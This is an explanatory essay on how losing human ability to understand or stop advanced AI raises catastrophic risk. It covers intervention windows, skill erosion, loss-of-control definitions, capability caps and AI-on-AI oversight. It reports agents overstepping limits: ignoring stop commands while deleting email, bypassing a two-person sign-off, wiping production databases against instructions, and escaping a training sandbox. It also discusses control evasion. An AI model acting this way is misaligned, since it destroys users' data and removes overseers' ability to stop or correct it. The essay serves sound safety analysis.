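# Loss of Human Ability to Understand or Counter Advanced AI as a Risk Factor

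## What it means to be unable to understand or counter an AI system

People oversee AI systems much as they oversee each other's work, by looking at what a system is doing, judging whether it is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. This takes time and skill. AI systems work faster than the people responsible for them, hold more material in memory, and run in many copies at once, so those people may lose the ability to follow the work or stop it. A fault that someone would otherwise have caught early could then continue until it does serious damage. People disagree about how far this has already happened and how much weight it deserves in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

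The concern is older than the technology. Writing in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common assumption that a machine stays open to human interference at any time simply because people made it. He granted that people can perhaps comprehend, sooner or later, any machine they are able to build. His argument turns on how much later:

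1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people. They need not be more intelligent to do so.
2. Working out how a machine reached its result takes people time, and nothing guarantees that they will need less time than the machine needs to finish.
3. People keep the right to criticise and correct the machine throughout, but criticism that arrives after the event changes nothing. A driver may see the wall, react correctly and still hit it.
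4. Human action works by feedback, meaning that people act on information about how things are going. A working off switch is therefore not enough, because without timely information nobody knows when to use it.
5. Where the machine's action is both fast and irrevocable, the remaining safeguard comes before the start: people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

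The fourth step is the least obvious, and Wiener explained it with a comparison from neurology. A paralysed patient cannot move, whereas a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot reliably sense where his limbs are. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has full legal authority over the factory the whole time, but even a process that takes months can be too fast to control if the owner's information arrives more slowly.

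The argument applies only where a machine's actions are hard to undo or happen faster than feedback arrives, and much of the work machines do fits neither description. Some safeguards also operate at machine speed. A fuse, for example, cuts the current without anyone having to notice a fault. Much of the current disagreement about AI is over how far such automatic safeguards can replace people, who react more slowly.

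### Understanding and countering

Wiener's two patients correspond to two abilities that discussions of AI often treat as one. Understanding an AI system means knowing what it does, why, and what it will do next. Countering it means stopping, reversing or containing its actions, whether or not anyone understands them.

People can understand a system without being able to counter it, or the reverse. A driver sliding on black ice knows why the car is moving and where it will end up, but can do almost nothing about it. Someone whose washing machine starts banging can pull the plug without knowing what has broken.

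AI incidents show the same split between understanding a system and being able to counter it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported failures. In one, a director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems behave as intended, watched an AI system called OpenClaw begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She could see what was wrong, but the stop commands she repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, more than 200 emails were permanently lost. In another, a German man's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was away. He could not stop it remotely, so neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it without needing to know why it had started.

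Losing both abilities is worse than losing either one, because each partly makes up for the absence of the other. The driver on the ice can still warn the passengers and stay at home next time. The owner of the washing machine can safely remain ignorant of how it works, because unplugging it ruins only a load of washing. People with neither ability do not see that they should act and could not act if they did, so the harm continues until there is nothing left to damage or something unrelated interrupts it. Each loss also worsens the other. Engineers learn how a system behaves partly by halting it and examining it, and people who do not understand a system cannot tell which way of stopping it will work or what else stopping it will disrupt.

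Countering an AI system with little understanding of it is crude, though, and somebody still has to understand enough to recognise that something is wrong.

Hazard analysts make a similar distinction. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes four ways a controller can end up with a dangerous system. The controller may choose an unsafe action despite correct feedback, or because the feedback is corrupted, late or wrong. The controller may also give the right command, but the command never takes effect, or it arrives and the process does not respond as expected. The first two are problems of understanding and judgement, and the last two are problems of countering. They need different remedies, since better monitoring does not fix a disconnected stop button.

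### Agents and the time left to intervene

The distinction matters more as AI systems move from answering questions to taking actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions through tools, such as a code editor, an email account or a payment service, with little or no human input between steps. A person who asks a chatbot for advice can read the answer before acting on it, but an agent may have done much of the work before the person looks. Wang and colleagues attribute this change to how much work the agent does between points of human involvement, which is decided by whoever deploys it. The same model can therefore leave its user well or badly placed to intervene, depending on how it is deployed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that somebody has to judge the agent's work while it runs, because reviews of the finished result miss errors and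 testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions.

Whether anyone can understand or counter an AI system depends on oversight capacity, the combined ability of people, institutions and their tools to notice, understand, judge and correct what AI systems do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the human part of this capacity into authority, relevant skill, willingness to act, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with others who share the job. Even people who have all five may have no workable way to intervene.

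Authority is the easiest of these to grant, but it achieves little on its own. The EU's AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the requirement doesn't specify who may order the halt, on what evidence or with what expertise. Formal authority can also remain in place after people lose the control it was meant to give them. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the two-person sign-off that normally protects live systems, even though the rule was still in force. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

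Even a skilled and willing overseer needs time. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harmful process and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm any longer. If $W$ is its length, people succeed only when

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}} < W$$

where the three terms are the time they take to notice the sign, to decide what it means, and to make an intervention take effect. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, $W$ is sometimes tiny. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. Sometimes there is no window at all: a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

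The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control over AI will be gradual in most cases, as models gain influence over social, economic and official decisions. The window for acting may then last years, but because no single event makes the loss obvious, noticing it ($t_{\text{notice}}$) can take up most of that time.

People can also counter a system without understanding it. If they stop it first and investigate later, they reduce $t_{\text{judge}}$ in the inequality to almost nothing, but they also act on false alarms. This tradeoff is a good one when stopping the system does little harm, as with an experimental agent, and a bad one when a hospital or a power grid depends on it.

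### A gap that widens from both sides

The capability gap is how far an AI system exceeds the people responsible for it in speed, memory, knowledge or skill at a given kind of task. People can have enough oversight capacity even when the gap is large. For example, a person who loses to a chess program can still turn it off.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the comparison that matters for safety into a formula,

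$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

in which $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for the consequential capabilities of AI at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}$ for society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. $G$ grows whenever the first quantity rises faster than the second. They are careful about what follows. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand. A growing $G$ may still leave a comfortable margin, and a constant one may already be unsafe.

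Improvement in AI is the obvious reason the gap between AI systems and people would widen. Wiener had a small early example in the draughts programs of his day, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. How present-day systems compare with people in speed and volume is an empirical question.

People can also lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the most discussed case, a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced routine AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain part of the drop. An earlier randomised trial had also found no benefit from this class of assistance, which is hard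 to reconcile with the idea that doctors came to depend on it. The evidence from aviation is stronger. Automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but erodes their awareness of the situation, their ability to diagnose failures and their sense of what to do next, which are the skills needed for oversight.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Participants with AI assistance were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, especially when they used the assistance passively.

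People can stop paying attention to a system even when they still have the skill to oversee it. One Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months before the trip on which he died. The system was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Having a lot of activity to monitor also wears down attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links the amount of activity that agents generate to fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

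So far, the evidence that human abilities are declining is too limited to support much. But even if people lost no ability at all, the gap between them and AI would still widen as AI improved.

### Risk factors, hazards and loss of control

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being a catastrophe itself. In a kitchen fire, a pan of hot oil on the stove is a hazard, something that could cause harm, and a burnt-out house is an outcome. A dead smoke alarm and an empty extinguisher are risk factors because they don't start a fire but make it more likely that a small one will grow. A working alarm corresponds roughly to the ability to understand an AI system and a working extinguisher to the ability to counter it, and a household with neither is in the worst position.

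This use of "risk factor" follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The report defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and risk factors as conditions that can increase either. Its example is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for criminals to obtain and misuse an AI system. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI, uses a broader term, "systemic risk source", for any factor that might give rise to a systemic risk alone or in combination with others, so it covers both direct causes of harm and conditions that contribute to it.

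Losing the ability to oversee AI systems is a risk factor whether the hazard is an agent pursuing the wrong goal, a criminal using a model that works as designed, or an ordinary bug. It can make disaster more likely, because small faults go uncorrected, and more severe, because those faults last longer.

The outcome people most often associate with this inability is loss of control, which broadly means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research compared definitions of the term and found that they diverge beyond this core idea. The definitions differ most sharply on whether people can regain control.

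The EU Code refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not imply that the loss is permanent. The research organisation RAND's definition covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It includes the scale of the damage but not whether control can be regained. Bengio and colleagues consider control lost only if regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". However, their glossary keeps an older phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

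These two phrases do not mean the same thing. Suppose the only way to stop a system were to shut down a country's data centres for a month. The path would be clear but the cost enormous, so the case would fit the wording in the main text of the Safety Report but arguably not the wording in its glossary. The distinction has a practical use in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which bases its emergency response framework on the difference between extremely costly and impossible recovery.

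The definitions can disagree on whether an incident counts as loss of control. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues argue that such a case is loss of control under the EU Code, because nobody could reliably direct the agent, but not under the Safety Report's "no clear path" wording, because regaining control was simple. They therefore sort events by degree of loss of control instead of choosing one threshold.

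The EU wording describes the loss of a human ability, which makes the risk factor nearly the same as the outcome. It seems better to keep them separate, because an organisation can lose the ability to oversee a system and go for years without an accident. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), however, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

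There are three competing views on how to respond to the loss of human capacity. Proponents of the first would limit the capability gap itself, arguing that people cannot safely rely on systems too far beyond their ability to check. Proponents of the second would have AI systems oversee other AI systems, so that oversight is no longer limited by human speed and skill. Proponents of the third, including Stix and colleagues, would restrict what a system can access and is permitted to do, and support those restrictions with institutions and emergency plans. The disagreement is largely about facts: whether people with good tools can keep up with the speed and volume of AI work, whether they can still discover a model's capabilities and aims even if it can recognise a test, whether AI overseers catch the failures that people miss or miss the same ones, and whether anyone can stop a failing system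 and contain the harm in time. If people can neither keep up nor discover a model's aims, and AI overseers miss the same failures, then safety depends mostly on limits on access, which are sufficient only if stopping and containment work in practice.

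## The view that the capability gap itself must be limited

People who want to limit the capability gap can accept that today's safeguards mostly work. They claim that any safeguard works only up to a certain size of gap, and that beyond it, adding more safeguards of the same kind does not help. People design safeguards against what they can foresee. A monitor flags behaviour that its designers considered suspicious, and an access restriction closes the routes they knew about. A system far more skilled than its designers has options that none of them foresaw, and if it also works far faster, it can take one before anyone reacts. If the same people, with the same blind spots, built the monitor, the restrictions and the shutdown procedure, a large gap could cause all of them to fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

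This leaves open how large a gap is too large. The writers who have taken the argument furthest are mostly discussing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. They reach their conclusion for quite different reasons.

### Speed, complexity and wrong goals

The most direct version of this view is *Control Inversion* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He defines meaningful control of a system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that nobody would have this control over a superintelligence, for three reasons. Controlling it would be a contest against a faster and better strategist. Even if its goals matched its operators' goals, they could not follow its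 actions closely enough for their control to mean much. And competing companies and countries have reasons to hand over decisions and skimp on safeguards.

The second reason is the most relevant to oversight, because it doesn't depend on ill will. Suppose an AI-run organisation works fifty times as fast as the person in charge of it. While that person sleeps for eight hours, it does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. The morning briefing has to condense those ten weeks into something the person can read quickly, and the AI decides what to include. If the person approves whatever the briefing recommends, their control is nominal, but if they insist on checking the work, the organisation slows to their pace and loses most of the advantage that justified building it. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 435*, reports Aguirre's conclusion that AI will increasingly take power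 away from people, whereas a tool gives power to its user.

People run organisations that they cannot follow in detail. A health minister, for example, does not read patient files, but relies on auditors, journalists and rival officials who are roughly as clever and fast as the staff they watch. No human could watch a superintelligence this way, so Aguirre's argument depends on whether other AI systems could.

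Aguirre mostly takes a large gap for granted. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to expect one. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals in the board game Go to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training without any record of human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains. MIRI therefore thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall for long near the level of the best human scientists.

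The transistor figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large model performs billions of operations to produce a single word. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most human work. Still, MIRI points out that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people, so at least the claim about speed does not depend on Go.

A fast and able system need not be dangerous, but MIRI also claims that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, because developers reward behaviour they can observe and cannot directly choose the goals behind it. Two MIRI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, add that developers could not simply learn from their mistakes. In a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains their comparison with space missions. Rocket engineers have a precise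 theory of what they are doing, but they can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, so the real test of a lander is the landing, and the Mars Polar Lander apparently crashed. AI developers lack such a theory, and the first real test of their control over a superintelligence would likewise come when it was already able to escape.

The weakest step here is probably the one from wrong goals to catastrophe. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, supports this step by arguing that a large strategic edge can make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. But *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether a powerful AI would turn its power against people at all. If that doubt is justified, it weakens MIRI's case much more than it weakens Aguirre's second reason, which does not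 assume hostility.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the dispute over rogue AI distracts from the main danger, that superintelligence would confer power and lower the barriers to dangerous technologies. This strengthens the case for limits, because a cap on capability reduces what a malicious user can do, while better alignment may only make a system more useful to that user.

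Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people's ability to explain and predict advanced AI is limited in principle. He makes the argument most fully in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). A complete account of why a very complex system made a decision may be too long for anyone to understand, and a shorter one leaves out things that affected the decision. So for some decisions no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. People also cannot always predict what a more capable system will do, since anyone who could always predict a better chess player's next move could play equally well.

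Yampolskiy illustrates degrees of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car follows the order literally, it brakes in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible car waits until it can pull over safely, and a still more capable one works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. A car that has taken over completely stops at a gym without being asked, because exercise would do the passenger good. At each step the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. He concludes that people cannot keep full control of a superior system and also get the full benefit of its judgement.

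He sets a very high standard. Patients accept surgery even though nobody can explain a surgeon's decisions with full accuracy. His arguments show that some risk always remains, but they cannot show how much. Even a small remaining risk matters if one error could be catastrophic and the system makes many decisions. If each of a million independent decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 63%.

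### The computability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, offer what looks like a mathematical proof. It rests on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The argument about containment reduces to his result:

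1. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take an arbitrary program $T$ and input $I$, without knowing whether $T$ ever finishes on $I$.
3. Write a new program $P$ that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, so that this step harms nobody. If $T$ finishes, $P$ then does something harmful.
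4. By construction, $P$ causes harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$.
5. Running the harm checker on $P$ would therefore settle whether $T$ halts. Since $T$ and $I$ could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require predicting the effects of arbitrary programs.

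The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that any particular system is impossible to contain. Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints the date and stops, and engineers have proved safety properties of much larger programs by writing them with a proof in mind. Turing's result also allows for a checker that rejects every program it cannot verify. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, which is a drawback but not a danger. Containment does not always require prediction, either. A timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop a program even if it would otherwise have run forever.

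*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, likewise concludes that the result does not preclude practical work on the safety of future AI. The theorem is also hard to use as an argument for limiting the capability gap, because it has nothing to do with intelligence. It applies to any general programming language and would hold even if AI systems were no more capable than the people overseeing them. It still matters in practice, because the more varied the programs a system may write and run, the more often a cautious checker has to refuse them, and the more the system's owners will want to relax the checker.

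### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that could happen without an AI escaping human control or being hostile. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because of laws and votes, but also because they need people to do the work.

Firms pay people because they need their labour, and people influence what firms produce by spending their wages. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose much of that income, and firms produce for whoever still has money, including businesses run largely by AI. In culture, people have so far written the songs, spread the rumours and decided which ideas to pass on. As AI systems produce more of this material and choose who sees it, ideas can spread without being as useful or appealing to people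 as they once had to be. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers have had to offer the population something in return. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing needs much less from its population. Countries that live on oil money give some idea of how such a government might treat its citizens.

The three processes reinforce each other. For example, AI-run businesses can pay for lobbying and media campaigns that weaken the rules protecting people's economic position.

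Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its owner does not stop this, because the owners are under pressure themselves. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. The overall result can be one that nobody wanted even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. People may have decades to intervene, but they lose the means to do so over that time. For example, strikes stop working once employers no longer need the strikers.

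The main reply is that loyal AI systems would help people defend their position. Voters with AI advisers that understood the economy and acted in their interests would see the problem coming, and millions of them could organise, bargain and change the law. People would also keep their property and votes, much as pensioners have income and political influence without working. The reply seems to explain how people would stay informed better than how they would keep their bargaining power. Knowing that their bargaining position is getting worse does not improve it, and property and voting rights need institutions that enforce them. The reply works best if people secure those rights early, while others still need their work.

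*Gradual Disempowerment* also offers only weak support for capping capability. Employers replace people when AI is good enough and cheaper, which could happen with systems no more capable than an ordinary employee, so a cap at human level would do little to prevent it. The paper better supports limiting which decisions, and how much of the economy, people hand over to AI.

### Proposals to limit the gap

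In October 2026 the idea of a cap was being discussed by people close to the AI companies.

Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, a conference of lab executives, officials and non-profits, wanted to limit how intelligent future systems may become, though they gave few details. A limit could apply, for example, to the use of AI models for AI research, the computing power available to a system, the number of copies of itself it may run, or the capability of the systems a lab may release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research and train their successors.

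OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 and signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, makes a more specific proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The reasoning is close to Aguirre's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the warning that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

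As a yardstick OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or fragments of words), its logarithm is

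$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call the logarithm pretraining loss, after the first stage of training.

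OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexity values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model. Small differences in perplexity can therefore accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

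Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the evaluation format. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route.

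The first drawback is easy to see in figures that Kaplan gives for OpenAI's models, next to their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss advances from reasoning methods.

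Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for preventing the development of superintelligence, in part through hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and suggests a training cap of $10^{27}$ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Aguirre's training cap would not have affected them.

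The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Unlike a cap, a limit on growth allows any level of capability if it is reached slowly enough. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so the law might take effect after the growth it is meant to slow.

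### What a limit would have to measure, and who could check it

Perplexity measures only the AI side of the capability gap. It also offers no natural point at which AI equals people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that small language models already predicted the next token better than people did. Nobody knows in advance what a model with a given perplexity will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

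A limit on the gap should therefore depend on tests of oversight capacity. OpenAI similarly says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss could still be useful as a trigger for these tests. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a lab could be required to test its oversight before going further if the predicted drop in loss is unusually large.

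A limit that applies only at release would leave the widest gap inside the labs, where AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 describes the November one as a marked step up from the company's best public model.

Verification is harder still. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that the proposal amounts to saying there are no limits. This seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only when a lab produces evidence would still constrain the lab. However, someone other than the lab has to judge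 that evidence.

At present each lab measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two labs' curves but not the values. Giving outsiders access only partly helps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used confidential material from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but still doesn't let the public check the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

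Not even this exists between countries. Newton writes that no single lab or country could impose such limits, that the means of enforcing them do not exist yet, and that the current US government opposes them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy paper that urges the United States to build technology for verifying possible agreements. Computing power is probably the easiest thing to verify, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but McCandlish's figures show that it is a poor guide to capability.

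### What delay costs

Limiting AI capabilities would delay benefits as well as dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, with medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and enough material abundance to transform living standards (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). People who would have lived to receive those treatments may die during a delay. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect decisions about new weapons and concentrated power to arrive in rapid succession and be hard to reverse, which is a reason to go slower. Spreading a century of progress over twenty years would still be five times the normal pace, and would give institutions much longer to respond.

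A lab that holds back alone also loses ground to competitors. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. OpenAI argues for shared rules because less careful developers could catch up during a pause, and the most capable systems may then end up with people who oversee them worse.

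A shared pause could also leave a larger gap when it ends. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's concern that labs would use the time to find better ways to train models, so that capability jumps when the limit is lifted. A pause at best holds back AI capabilities, and it makes people safer in the long run only if their capacity for oversight grows in the meantime. A year's pause might be worthwhile if people spent it building and testing better monitoring, but the gap would end up larger if labs refined their training methods while oversight stood still.

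## The view that AI systems can oversee other AI systems for us

Supporters of AI oversight hope to avoid a pause in AI development, because each advance that makes models harder to supervise also provides a more capable supervisor. AI overseers would examine a system's work, and people would judge only the points those overseers flagged.

This view depends on the claim that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pen and paper, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes a minute. For work like this, an overseer can be much less capable than the system that did it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker overseers, human or AI, judge the work of stronger systems.

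Computer science has a formal version of the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. The P versus NP problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, though nobody has proved it. Even a proof would help overseers only a little, because the question covers only problems whose answers are quick to check. Much real work is slow to check. In a few minutes, a programmer can hide a flaw that takes a reviewer days to find, and it may take decades to see whether a pension reform was a good idea.

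### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics offers the clearest case of people safely relying on work they cannot follow. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The result concerns two quantities that mathematicians compute from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are almost identical, except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. For an $n \times n$ grid, the determinant needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

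$$\exp\left(\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)\right)$$

operations, where $\Omega$ allows for a constant factor. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $\exp(k \log n)$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$ however large $k$ is. So no shortcut like the one for the determinant exists.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, has no human author and comes with 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A proof of this kind works as follows:

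1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, including a definition of every term in it.
2. Somebody, in this case an AI model, writes a proof in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.
3. Lean checks each step mechanically, and rejects the whole proof if a single one fails.

The third step does not depend on who wrote the proof, how clever they were or what they wanted. When 张 reported on the result two days later, no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand. Some proofs will never be checked that way. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, day and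 night, would need five and a half years to read it.

新智元 points out that Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, so people still have to read the theorem. If an assumption is missing or a definition has changed, a flawless proof may prove something else. Checking the statement is usually manageable because it is much shorter than the proof.

Formal verification depends on an exact statement of what to prove, and most real tasks have none. Nobody can write down in a proof language like Lean what makes a hospital rota fair or a research plan promising. Software engineers can state some properties exactly, such as that a program always sorts a list correctly, but a program can provably meet its specification and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out.

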